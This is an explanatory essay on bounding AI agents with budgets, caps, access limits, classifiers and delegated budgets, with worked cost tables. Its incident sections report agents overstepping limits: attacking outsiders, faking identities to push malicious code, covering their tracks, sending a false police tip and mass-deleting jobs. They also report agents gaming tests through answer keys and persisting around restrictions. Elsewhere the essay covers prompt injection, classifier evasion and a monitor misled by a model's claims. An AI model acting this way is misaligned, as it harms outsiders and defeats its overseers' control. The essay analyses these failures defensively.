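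Small losses are harder to limit because they look like normal business. Suppose the online shop's agent pays 200 refunds a day, all under the $100 limit, and 5% of them go to customers who aren't owed one. If these mistaken refunds average $30, the shop loses $300 a day, or about $110,000 a year, without reaching any limit. A daily cap tight enough to prevent the loss would also block legitimate refunds.

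A rule that checks each refund separately does no better. Lee and Lee admit that their own checks don't address cases where an agent reaches a forbidden outcome through permitted steps. They consider this a serious gap because planning agents are designed to break goals into steps. The shop could find the problem by sampling. An employee who investigated 20 randomly chosen refunds a week would have a 64% chance of finding a bad one in the first week and a 98% chance within four weeks.

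### Attackers, users and secrets

An attacker who hijacks an agent can use everything the agent can reach. Access limits reduce that reach however persuasive the planted text is, but they rarely eliminate it. Cowork's files, for example, left through a permitted address. Behavior constraints further restrict what the attacker can do, but 4 attacks still succeeded against Ray's strict gate. Either kind of limit fails if planted text can rewrite it, as happened when text in a camera seller's catalog raised a $50 ceiling to $80.

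When the principal makes the harmful request, it matters who controls the limit. Anthropic (2026) describes people who abused its Haiku, Sonnet and Opus models between December 2025 and August 2026. A budget wouldn't restrain such users, because they set it and can raise it. The AI provider's training and classifiers are harder for them to remove, but may not detect that the request is harmful. An employer can set a bound that its staff can't loosen, such as a company-wide network limit. That limit would have protected the credentials in Anthropic's exercise with the malicious setup prompt.

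A budget doesn't prevent leaks. For example, putting less money in a Robinhood agentic account doesn't hide the customer's other balances. To stop a leak completely, the principal has to keep the data away from the agent or keep the agent from sending anything out. Rules about content are less reliable because code like Lee and Lee's protects only the fields it names.

Deleting the only copy of the 200 recordings would also cost almost nothing. Here a hard behavior constraint can work as well as an access limit, because code can usually recognize a deletion request and refuse it. Many other irreversible acts have no form that code can recognize. An email that insults the researcher's main funder looks like any other email to a program that checks only the address. A backup would make the deletion reversible but would not undo the email.

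### Harm to outsiders

A principal normally sets a budget by what it can afford to lose, without counting the losses of other people, who have no say in the amount. When Knight Capital's software failed, traders outside the firm also got worse prices, and anyone setting a limit to protect Knight's capital would have left those traders' losses out. An agent can also harm strangers without spending any money.

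In July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, gave agents a hacking exercise in which they had to find a protected piece of data on a simulated network. It ran the exercise 122 times with seven models. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, an agent took action against real people or organizations that had no part in the exercise in 10 of those runs. AISI counted 19 such actions, 17 by Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 and 2 by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol.

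In the most serious case, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real open-source project used by the public. It researched the project's maintainers, invented several identities and used them to pressure a maintainer into approving the code. When someone publicly challenged the submission, the agent edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless. It also sent messages and files to real people to get them, or their AI tools, to run malicious code.

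The maintainer refused the submission. A member of the public was suspicious of the code and opened it only in an isolated environment. AISI found no evidence of real-world harm but acknowledged that in several cases harm was only narrowly avoided, and that avoiding it depended on people being alert.

The agents reached the internet without escaping from a sandbox, because AISI had given them access so that they could download tools. It had also switched off the developers' cyber classifiers to measure the models' full abilities. It hadn't told the agents to leave real people alone, because it hadn't been clear that models with alignment training needed such an instruction. The virtual machines isolated the agents from AISI's other systems, which no agent tried to attack, but nothing similar protected strangers on the internet.

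Willison found the lack of any network sandboxing the most surprising part of the report. He considered the attacks on real targets "entirely unsurprising" given the missing sandboxing and the disabled classifiers.

Monitoring limited the damage only after a delay. The activity ran from July 25 to July 28, when AISI's security team noticed data leaving through an anonymity network. AISI ended every run within an hour of that alert, but its general security monitoring wasn't designed to watch the evaluation in real time. Such a delay matters more for messages, which can't be taken back once people have read them, than for a cloud bill, which the provider can forgive.

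AISI and Anthropic published further assessments on October 23. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that nine of 43 Mythos 5 runs affected outsiders. According to Bot Mutiny's *Claude Mythos 5 Fake Identities in UK AISI Test* (2026), Anthropic called the use of fake identities "a severe form of dishonesty." UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026) treats the model's failure to respect limits as an additional cause, and states that test environments must prevent harm whether or not models behave as expected.

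Two weeks earlier, Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) had described milder cases, in which Claude models ran commands on outside servers, submitted sensitive forms on real websites, and obtained data that required a token or a fee. Some of the sites belonged to US government agencies. Anthropic judged that these cases had minimal real-world impact and were much less severe than the security incidents it had reported earlier.

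In one case, Anthropic asked Claude Haiku 4.5 to invent and carry out example tasks on randomly selected web pages. On July 18, it reached a Philadelphia police site about unsolved murders and submitted a tip. It wrote that it remembered seeing someone who matched the description, although the site gave no description of the killer.

According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026), Anthropic had told the model never to log in, create accounts, enter personal data, buy anything or submit anything destructive, "but the instructions did not rule out form submissions." A false murder tip is arguably destructive, but whoever wrote the list evidently hadn't thought of that case.

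Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that the police found the tip in their records, marked as spam, and confirmed that it had never reached them for investigation. They learned of it from Anthropic on October 7, 81 days after the model sent it. They called the delay "unacceptable" and pointed out that unsolved cases involve grieving families. Anthropic suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations until it could confirm that its monitoring would reliably catch such behavior.

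A budget of zero would not have stopped the false tip, because submitting a form is free. A rule against submitting forms would have helped, especially if code enforced it, but it would also have ruled out many of the tasks Anthropic wanted the model to try.

### Agents that work around restrictions

Anthropic attributes most of the behavior in its October report to what it calls persistence, in which Claude "works around a restriction instead of stopping." AISI gives a similar explanation for the July actions. In some runs, a mistake in the prompt led the agent to believe it couldn't solve the exercise without exceeding its scope. But agents also attacked outsiders in some runs where they had the instructions they needed.

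Some workarounds are less alarming. Anthropic has seen Claude search a project's past versions for the answers to a coding test. It has also seen Claude identify the benchmark it was taking so that it could decrypt the answer key. A rule against looking at the answer file would not have prevented the first workaround if the answers were also in the project's history.

A budget may stop an agent from taking a paid route to causing harm but leave a free one open. In September, Anthropic assessed four incidents in which Claude models had gained unauthorized access to real organizations' systems during hacking exercises. In one, Mythos 5 needed an email address to publish a malicious software package. It couldn't pay for the phone number required to register one, so it found a free email service instead. Fifteen systems installed the package, and the model used credentials from one of them to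 enter a security company's database.

An access limit with no gaps blocks every route that crosses it. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* reports that the company found no case of a model breaking out to reach forbidden outside resources in recent evaluations run inside its own sandbox tools. The company did find that models had exploited mistakes in how staff configured the sandboxes, though without compromising any outside system. The agents that attacked Hugging Face likewise used a permitted download service to communicate.

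Behavior constraints can still make workarounds much less common. Lee and Lee cite the report on the Hugging Face attack, which found that OpenAI's normal product setup and instructions can make models over a hundred times less likely to compromise infrastructure. That reduction is valuable to anyone running a few agents, but a company that runs a million may still see attacks.

### Are tight resource bounds enough?

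Cutting off the internet would have prevented the fake identities, the false tip and the attacks that Anthropic assessed in September. Anthropic agrees that its four incidents wouldn't have happened in isolated environments. This limit would have worked without anyone predicting that a model might invent people to pressure a stranger, which is a good reason to prefer resource bounds where they are practical.

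However, the builders have to implement the boundary correctly. In all four incidents, the prompt told Claude it had no internet access, but a configuration error had left the connection open. The principal believed it had set a hard limit, but there was only a false statement in the prompt.

The problem also took a long time to discover. Anthropic identified three of the incidents after scanning about 141,000 transcripts. That scan missed another set of transcripts from runs with internet access, which included an incident from January. Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as serious. Trying to reach an outside website from each new environment would have taken much less work.

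A boundary strict enough to prevent all harm may also prevent the agent from doing its job. The shop could make its refund agent harmless by disconnecting it from the payment system, but then the agent couldn't issue refunds. A shopping agent has to contact sellers, and an agent that answers complaints has to read text from strangers. AISI wanted its agents to have the same access as a capable human attacker, because a test with less access might understate what the models can do.

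The agents in AISI's test needed only a site where they could post, not full internet access, to harm outsiders. If AISI had used an allowlist that included GitHub for downloading tools, the agents might still have been able to submit code there and write to the project's maintainers. A better limit would have allowed downloads but blocked uploads, comments and new accounts, which would make it a hard behavior constraint rather than a resource bound.

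AISI plans to use more detailed network controls in its hacking exercises, as it already did in all its other evaluations, and to require a reason for granting internet access. Open internet access is no longer standard in its cyber tests, according to Anthropic. These changes should prevent many incidents like the one in July. They won't help much if the agent can do harm through a service it is permitted to use, such as the shop's refund system.

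### Does a well-behaved model need bounds?

The opposite view is that training will eventually make bounds unnecessary. Unlike any boundary, good behavior can apply in situations the builders never considered. In one of the September cases, an internal Anthropic model broke into outsiders' accounts but stopped when it realized the accounts were real. In another, Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company with the same name as its fictional target, downloading user data and deleting records. The model knew the company was real but assumed it was part of the exercise. When Anthropic replayed parts of the run with clues that nobody had authorized the attack, Opus 4.7 went ahead much less often.

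Newer models also seem to behave better. Anthropic built a hacking exercise whose only solution lay outside the permitted scope. Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in about 80% of attempts, compared with about 30% for Claude Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1. But even at a 30% rate, a model has a 97% chance of taking such an action at least once in ten attempts, if the attempts are independent. The exercise was designed to provoke bad behavior, so these rates are weak evidence about ordinary work.

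The larger difficulty is knowing whether a model is well behaved before giving it access. Anthropic's testing before release hadn't revealed misalignment as severe as Mythos 5's. Even the internal model's good behavior may have been luck, since it continued its attack in most replays. Models can also behave better because they recognize that they are being tested. According to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), AISI and Anthropic disagree about whether newer models attacked less because they recognized the test or because they were better trained.

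In separate evaluations, UK AISI found that neither Claude Mythos Preview nor Opus 4.7 spontaneously tried to sabotage safety research. It called this encouraging but said it couldn't conclude that models would never do so, partly because the models may have realized they were being tested.

A model's stated reasons don't settle the question. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, replayed AISI's exercise in simulations. Mythos 5 often concluded, for invalid reasons, that the people it was targeting were simulated. It also often attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said that attacking would harm real people. The researchers found similar results in other companies' models, though the problem was especially prominent in Mythos 5.

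Such reasoning can mislead other models too. When Anthropic tested its monitors on the three incidents it had studied in depth, a monitor that read the model's reasoning missed the Mythos 5 case because it treated the claim that everything was simulated as true. Claude Fable 5's cyber classifiers would have blocked all three incidents, and the auto mode classifier would have blocked two. These classifiers, which Anthropic had switched off for testing, are safeguards separate from the model's own good behavior.

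Better behavior can also lead people to take greater risks. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic's Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* notes that Anthropic described Mythos Preview as both its best-aligned model so far and the one that posed the greatest alignment-related risk. Both can be true if the model fails less often but can do more damage when it fails.

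A model that never misbehaved would still need bounds, because other people can steal its credentials and use them, as they did in the Bedrock theft.

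## Combining caps and rules

An agent can do serious damage with powerful credentials that its owner gave it. Malhotra (2026), in *Give the Agent a Budget, Not a Token*, describes a case at Anthropic, where he works on the systems that test and merge the company's code. An agent was deleting computing jobs that it believed nobody needed. One of the commands it used to select them returned nothing, which removed the filter and selected every job. The agent deleted about 200 jobs, belonging to about 20 engineers, in 90 seconds. Some were long training runs that may not have saved their progress.

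The agent was using Malhotra's own token, which permitted all those deletions. Malhotra argues against taking away the agent's permission to delete, because it will eventually have a legitimate reason to delete something, and an engineer will go back to pressing Enter on its behalf. He would replace the yes-or-no permission with a budget that covers how much the agent may do, how fast, what it can undo and who will notice.

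### Malhotra's remedies

Malhotra would give the agent a limited allowance for every action that changes something, and the allowance would refill over time. The agent needs no approval until it uses up the allowance, and then code blocks further requests until more becomes available. The allowance can be larger in the agent's own workspace than in a shared one. After the deletions, a neighboring team wrote code that caps deletions per hour for each workspace and type of resource. Engineers can override this cap, but the override won't run inside an agent's session, so the agent has to ask a person.

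Malhotra estimates that a limit like this would have stopped the agent after a few tens of jobs, but the agent could start deleting again once the allowance refilled. If the cap were 30 deletions an hour and the agent kept trying, it would delete the 200th job about six hours after the first. Six hours is long enough for somebody to complain about missing jobs during a working day, but perhaps not overnight.

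He also distinguishes actions by whether people would notice a mistake. His team runs a service that skips unreliable tests so that they don't hold up other people's work. If an agent wrongly turns a test back on, engineers see the build fail and can skip the test again. If the agent wrongly skips a test, every check still passes and a bug may reach customers. The agent may therefore restore tests by itself, but only a person may skip one.

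AI Engineer's profile *Sachin Malhotra* points out that visible mistakes can still be permanent. The 20 engineers would have quickly noticed that their jobs were missing, but that wouldn't have restored the lost training. Malhotra therefore asks two more questions about each action: can the agent restore the previous state by itself, and would the damage be acceptable if it got the action wrong? If either answer is no, a second person has to authorize the action. For example, an agent may turn on a new feature for internal testers, read their bug reports and turn it off again. It may also propose releasing the feature to customers, but a person has to authorize the release.

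In August, the Australian Signals Directorate (2026), Australia's cyber security and electronic intelligence agency, described an agent that removed another customer from a waiting list to get what its user had asked for. The user hadn't explicitly approved the removal, and the agent couldn't undo it. A rate limit wouldn't have helped, because the agent needed to remove only one name.

Other problems appear only in the total. One of Anthropic's agents investigates failed test jobs and opens a discussion thread for each. One morning it opened far more threads than normal, and an alert paged the engineer on duty. Each thread was reasonable by itself, but dozens of jobs had failed with the same error because of a single infrastructure fault. An alert like this detects a change from the usual level, so it would miss a steady loss such as the online shop's mistaken refunds.

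The team fixed the duplicate threads by adding a sentence to the agent's instructions telling it to look for a shared cause first. Malhotra estimates that a sentence like this works about 80% of the time. That is good enough for duplicate threads, which waste a little attention, but not for deletions. If each occasion is independent, an agent that follows an instruction 80% of the time has an 11% chance of following it ten times in a row.

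All of these limits depend on knowing which agent is acting. An agent that supplies its own name can use up the allowance for "Sachin" and continue as "Sachin two." At Anthropic, a proxy holds the real credentials and stamps each request with an identity that the agent can't edit. The company's cluster labels each job the agent launches with that identity, and any jobs that job starts inherit the label, so an agent that starts 50 jobs still has one budget.

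Starting a new session can have the same effect as changing names. *Bounded Agents* presents a system that tracks what an agent has already done in a session and refuses dangerous combinations, such as reading a confidential file and then emailing an outsider. The system blocked 23 of 24 attacks designed to get around it. The remaining attack succeeded by reading the file in one session and sending the message in another.

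### Contain first, steer second

Anthropic advises builders to contain the agent's environment first and steer the model's behavior second, because training and classifiers will sometimes fail, and a hard boundary remains when they do. This order describes design priorities. When the agent is running, a classifier may well check an action before it reaches the boundary.

Hard rules can have gaps too. The system in *Bounded Agents* blocked all 544 attempts to steal data in one benchmark when it had its full list of forbidden combinations, but 39.9% succeeded when one pair was missing from the list. The list wouldn't have been needed to stop these attempts if the agent had no way to send anything out.

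Containing the agent first also helps because people learn which rules it needs from its mistakes. Malhotra's team wrote its rule about shared causes only after the agent had opened dozens of unnecessary threads. An owner who starts with rules has to run the agent without a boundary while finding out which rules are missing.

The main objection is that people who trust a boundary will watch less carefully and grant more access. Anthropic presents part of this as a benefit, since a tight perimeter "means you can relax oversight." *A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (Huang and Zhou, 2026) similarly notes that the sandbox around OpenAI's Codex makes its "full-auto" mode possible.

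Relaxing can go too far. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, review research on automation and find that people who supervise a system that rarely needs them lose the attention and skill to intervene. Bhatia and Neuman (2026), in *Protecting the System, Stranding the User*, worry that if a system can easily undo mistakes, its developers may weaken the checks that prevent them, much as some drivers may take more risks because they wear seat belts. Researchers still dispute that effect in drivers, and Bhatia and Neuman haven't measured it in agents.

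Organizations may also expand an agent's access for convenience. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), written with agencies from four other countries, describes a hypothetical organization that gives a procurement agent broad access to its finances, email and contracts "to reduce friction." The organization reviews the agent's permissions only at the start, and other agents come to trust it. An attacker who compromises a minor tool then inherits the agent's privileges and can approve payments without triggering an alert.

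None of this is a good reason to steer first. People can also become complacent about a classifier that rarely fails, and without a boundary, nothing limits the damage when it does. Owners also lose little by no longer approving every action, since only 13.6% of the testers in Anthropic's experiment refused a clearly dangerous command. The objection is stronger against raising limits, or using a boundary as an excuse to ignore harm it doesn't cover. How much carelessness a cap can make up for depends on the size of the cap and how much more often carelessness leads to failures.

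### A purchasing agent with both limits

Suppose a company gives an agent 1,000 purchasing tasks over 20 working days. On average, 1% of them go wrong, and each failure costs $5,000 if nothing stops it. The company can issue a virtual card with a hard limit of $200 for each task. It can also have a classifier check each order before payment. Assume the classifier misses 17% of the failures, as Claude Code's auto mode did with overeager actions, although a classifier for purchases could do better or worse.

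The company should then expect ten failures, of which the classifier misses 1.7 on average.

| Limits | Expected loss | Worst case |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 10 × $5,000 = $50,000 | 1,000 × $5,000 = $5 million |
| Classifier alone | 1.7 × $5,000 = $8,500 | $5 million |
| $200 cap alone | 10 × $200 = $2,000 | 1,000 × $200 = $200,000 |
| Both | 1.7 × $200 = $340 | $200,000 |

The cap reduces the expected loss more than the classifier does because it cuts each loss to 4% of its former size, while the classifier cuts the number of losses to 17%. The classifier would help more if an uncapped failure cost less than about $1,180. Adding the classifier to the cap saves another $1,660, so it is worth adding if it costs less than $1.66 a task, including employees' time spent on good orders it blocks.

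The classifier doesn't improve the worst case, because it could miss every failure. If failures and misses are independent, missing every failure is extremely unlikely, and there is less than a 1% chance that more than five bad orders get through. The loss would then almost always be at most $25,000 with the classifier alone and $1,000 with both limits.

If the company relied on the cap alone and relaxed its oversight, the failure rate would have to rise from 1% to 25% before the company lost more than it did with no limits. An increase that large seems unlikely. But if the company felt safe enough to raise the cap to $2,000 and give the agent ten times as many tasks, the expected loss would be $200,000 (100 failures at $2,000 each), four times the expected loss with no limits. The cap also doesn't protect confidential information that the agent might reveal to a seller, so careless oversight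 makes that risk worse.

### When failures aren't independent

Tasks can fail together even without an attacker. Suppose a software fault ruins all 1,000 tasks in 1% of months, nothing goes wrong in the other months, and the classifier has a 17% chance of missing the whole batch. The expected losses are the same as in the table, but the company now loses nothing in most months and occasionally suffers the worst case. With the classifier alone, the chance of losing more than $25,000 is still below 1%, but it now includes a 0.17% chance of losing $5 million.

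A deliberate attack raises the average too, because the attacker can look for something the classifier misses. For example, a seller might plant instructions on a catalog page that 300 of the 1,000 tasks will open. If each new wording has an independent 17% chance of getting past the classifier, the seller has an 84% chance of finding one that works within ten attempts and a 99% chance within 25. The seller can then leave that wording on the page.

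The classifier will now check nearly the same order 300 times and will probably approve it each time. If it does, the company loses 300 × $5,000, or $1.5 million, with the classifier alone, the same as with no classifier. With the cap, it loses $60,000. The cap still reduces each loss by 96%, but the total loss grows with the number of tasks the attacker can reach.

The company therefore also needs a cap on total spending. If a normal purchase costs $60, the agent spends about $3,000 a day on 50 tasks, and a daily cap of $4,500 leaves room for busy days. Without that cap, the 50 cards would allow $10,000 a day. Over the 20 days, the daily cap reduces the worst case from $200,000 to $90,000.

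An alert at $4,000 could end the attack much sooner. If 15 tasks a day each lose $200 and the other 35 cost $60 each, spending reaches $5,100, which triggers the alert and then the cap. But a patient seller who takes $80 each time would raise the daily total to only $3,300, below the alert threshold. A limit of $400 a day per seller would keep the loss from one seller to $8,000 over the month, provided the seller can't open new accounts under other names. Like Malhotra's limits, this one depends on an identity that the restricted party can't change.

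### How large to make the cap

A lower cap reduces the loss from each failure, but it also refuses more useful work. Suppose that every good order above the cap goes to an employee, who spends $15 worth of time placing it. With the classifier in place and independent failures, the monthly cost might be:

| Cap per task | Good orders refused | Cost of placing them by hand | Expected loss from failures | Total |
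|---|---|---|---|---|
| $100 | 150 | $2,250 | $170 | $2,420 |
| $200 | 50 | $750 | $340 | $1,090 |
| $500 | 10 | $150 | $850 | $1,000 |
| $1,000 | 2 | $30 | $1,700 | $1,730 |

The company should raise the cap as long as the extra expected loss is smaller than the saving in employees' time. On these numbers, a $500 cap is slightly better than a $200 cap. But without a daily cap, the 300-task attack would cost $90,000 more at $500 than at $200. If the chance of such an attack is more than one in a thousand each month, the $200 cap is cheaper.

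The figures for refused orders should come from records of real work, where a few tasks often cost far more than the rest. *Self-Programmed Execution for Language-Model Agents* (2026) reports what Codex spent on 80 command-line tasks at three effort settings. Only one or two tasks at each setting cost more than $5, but the most expensive cost $12.66. A $5 cap would have stopped at most 2.5% of tasks at any setting, while a cap high enough for all of them would have let a runaway task spend more than twice as much. On a separate set of 300 software repairs, no task cost more than $4.16, so different kinds of work should have different caps.

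Forecasts can be a poor substitute for such records. *Green SARC* (2026) tested agents with budgets set as fractions of a simple forecast of their token use (tokens are the pieces of text a model processes). Agents completed 97% of their runs with half the forecast amount, but only 49% with a quarter. Halving the budget had little effect because the agents used only about half the forecast even when their budgets were ample.

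Another method is to set the cap just above what most legitimate tasks need. *Trident* (2026) uses the 95th percentile of successful runs without attacks, which would give the purchasing agent a cap of about $200. The paper itself caps how much information from untrusted sources can influence an agent's plan. In replays of earlier runs with a tight cap, attacks on most models succeeded only 0.5% to 1.8% of the time, even if no user reviewed the agent's requests. But the cap also reduced the useful work agents completed under attack by 8 to 15 percentage points. These figures are estimates, since an agent that knew about the cap might have planned differently. The percentile method also doesn't account for how much harm a failure does, so the cap is the same whether a bad order costs $200 or closes the company.

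Several limits together block more work than one. In *Bounded Agents*, the full set of checks reduced the share of completed tasks by 13.9 percentage points, or by 8.6 points when a simulated person could approve high-impact actions. Sending refused requests to the simulated person therefore recovered more than a third of the lost work, though a real person would be slower and might approve bad requests.

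Refusing an action partway through a task can cause a loss. Bhatia and Neuman imagine an agent that pays a holding deposit on an apartment. The letting agency's own agent then demands the user's full bank history and biometric identification, and a security monitor stops the process. This protects the user's data but forfeits the deposit. A person might have negotiated with the agency or accepted the demand. Bhatia and Neuman want the system to let the user choose which loss to accept before it abandons such a task.

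Spending caps can cause the same problem. Under a $200 cap, the purchasing agent could pay a nonrefundable $150 deposit on equipment and then be unable to pay the remaining $100. The code should check the full price before it approves the deposit.

### Splitting a total among sub-agents

Many agents divide their work among sub-agents, which may have sub-agents of their own. If each one gets a new $4,500 budget, the company no longer has a $4,500 cap. *Retrieval-Conditioned Topology Selection with Provable Budget Conservation for Multi-Agent Code Generation* (2026) proves that the total stays within the original budget under certain assumptions, mainly that an agent's own spending plus the budgets it gives its sub-agents never exceeds its own budget. Retries have to come out of the same budget. Software can check the planned split before any agent starts work.

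*Agent Contracts* (2026) says a budget can be split among sub-agents equally, in proportion to the expected work, or by negotiation, and suggests holding back 10% to 15% for unexpected costs. If the company keeps 10% of its $4,500, three sub-agents can have $1,350 each. If it expects the first to do half the work and the others 30% and 20%, they get $2,025, $1,215 and $810. If the first finishes after spending $1,500, its unused $525 goes into the $450 reserve, which the others can draw on.

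Returning unused money is safe only if it really is unused. Zhu and Wang (2026), in *Fault-Tolerant Budget Conservation in Distributed Multi-Agent Delegation*, show how a correct split can still lead to overspending. Suppose a company authorizes two payments and assigns one each to workers A and B:

1. B makes its payment.
2. A sends its payment, but the confirmation gets lost.
3. The controller assumes that A has failed and returns its allowance to the pool.
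4. B uses that allowance to make another payment.
5. A's original payment goes through.

The company has now made three payments. Zhu and Wang would keep A's allowance reserved until the payment system confirms that the payment went through or proves that it never will. If neither happens, the allowance stays reserved permanently. This can leave money idle, but waiting alone doesn't make it safe to spend, because a late payment may still go through.

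A similar error can occur when two branches of the work reach the same agent. If two sub-agents ask the same reviewer for help and both pass along a reference to the same $500, the reviewer has $500 to spend, not $1,000. The code has to track the money itself rather than add up the amounts in the messages.

Each sub-agent should also get less access than its parent. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (2026) would give it only the permissions its part of the task requires. In *Bounded Agents*, a sub-agent also inherits a record of what its parent has already used, so delegating can't reset the count. By default, each sub-agent's ceiling for risky access is 70% of its parent's, which leaves about a third of the original ceiling after three levels. That default protects against a compromised sub-agent deep in the chain, but it would split money poorly if the deepest sub-agent makes the largest purchases.

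### Evidence for raising a limit

When an agent has worked well for a while, its owner will want to let it do more. *Are You Still the Agent I Authorized?* (Zhang and Zhang, 2026) separates the current limit from a ceiling that the user sets at the start. A good record can raise the limit toward the ceiling, but only the user can raise the ceiling. If the company sets the limit at $200 a task and the ceiling at $500, it has to assume a worst case of $500 a task, because an attacker might make the agent behave well until the limit rises. Google's billing maximum rises automatically, so it lacks the protection of a ceiling that only the user can raise.

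The worst case can be lower than the ceiling only if raising the limit requires evidence the agent can't produce for itself. Zhang and Zhang suggest an independent evaluator or a new signature from a person. An agent's reports of its own success and tests it could have altered wouldn't qualify.

Weber and Taneja (2026), in *The Digital Apprentice*, propose a more specific procedure based on how often people correct the agent's work. Before the agent gets more autonomy, its correction rate must be low and lower than it was three batches earlier, and a person must then authorize the change. If quality falls, the system automatically withdraws the extra autonomy. Taken literally, the requirement that the rate fall would hold back an agent that had needed no corrections in either batch.

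A low correction rate can also mean that reviewers have stopped checking. Weber and Taneja recommend planting errors to find out. If the company slips 20 bad orders into a month's reviews and the reviewer catches only four, the low correction rate is very weak evidence that the agent makes few mistakes.

For the purchasing agent, the first useful evidence would be a record of refused orders above $200 that employees later placed unchanged. If employees did this with 45 of the 50 refused orders, the cap cost the company $675 in unnecessary work. This suggests that a higher cap would be useful, but doesn't show that it would be safe.

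To estimate how often the agent fails, someone who didn't approve the orders should investigate a random sample. Finding no bad orders among 300 would show, with 95% confidence, that the failure rate is below about 1%. To show that it is below 0.1%, the company would need about 3,000 clean orders. Even that would be little evidence of how the agent would handle an attack nobody had tried yet, and a higher cap gives attackers more reason to try one.

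The company should therefore also hire outsiders to attack the agent at the proposed limit, and let them try many times and adapt. It should place an order just above the new limit to confirm that it is blocked, and check that the daily total still holds when several sub-agents buy at once. If the results are good, it could raise the cap to $300 and sample again before raising it further.

An agent's record can also go out of date. A new model, tool or sub-agent may make the old evidence irrelevant, and so may a new stage of the work, even if the agent hasn't changed. For example, a company whose agent has bought 3,000 boxes of office supplies without a mistake still has little reason to let it sign a lease.
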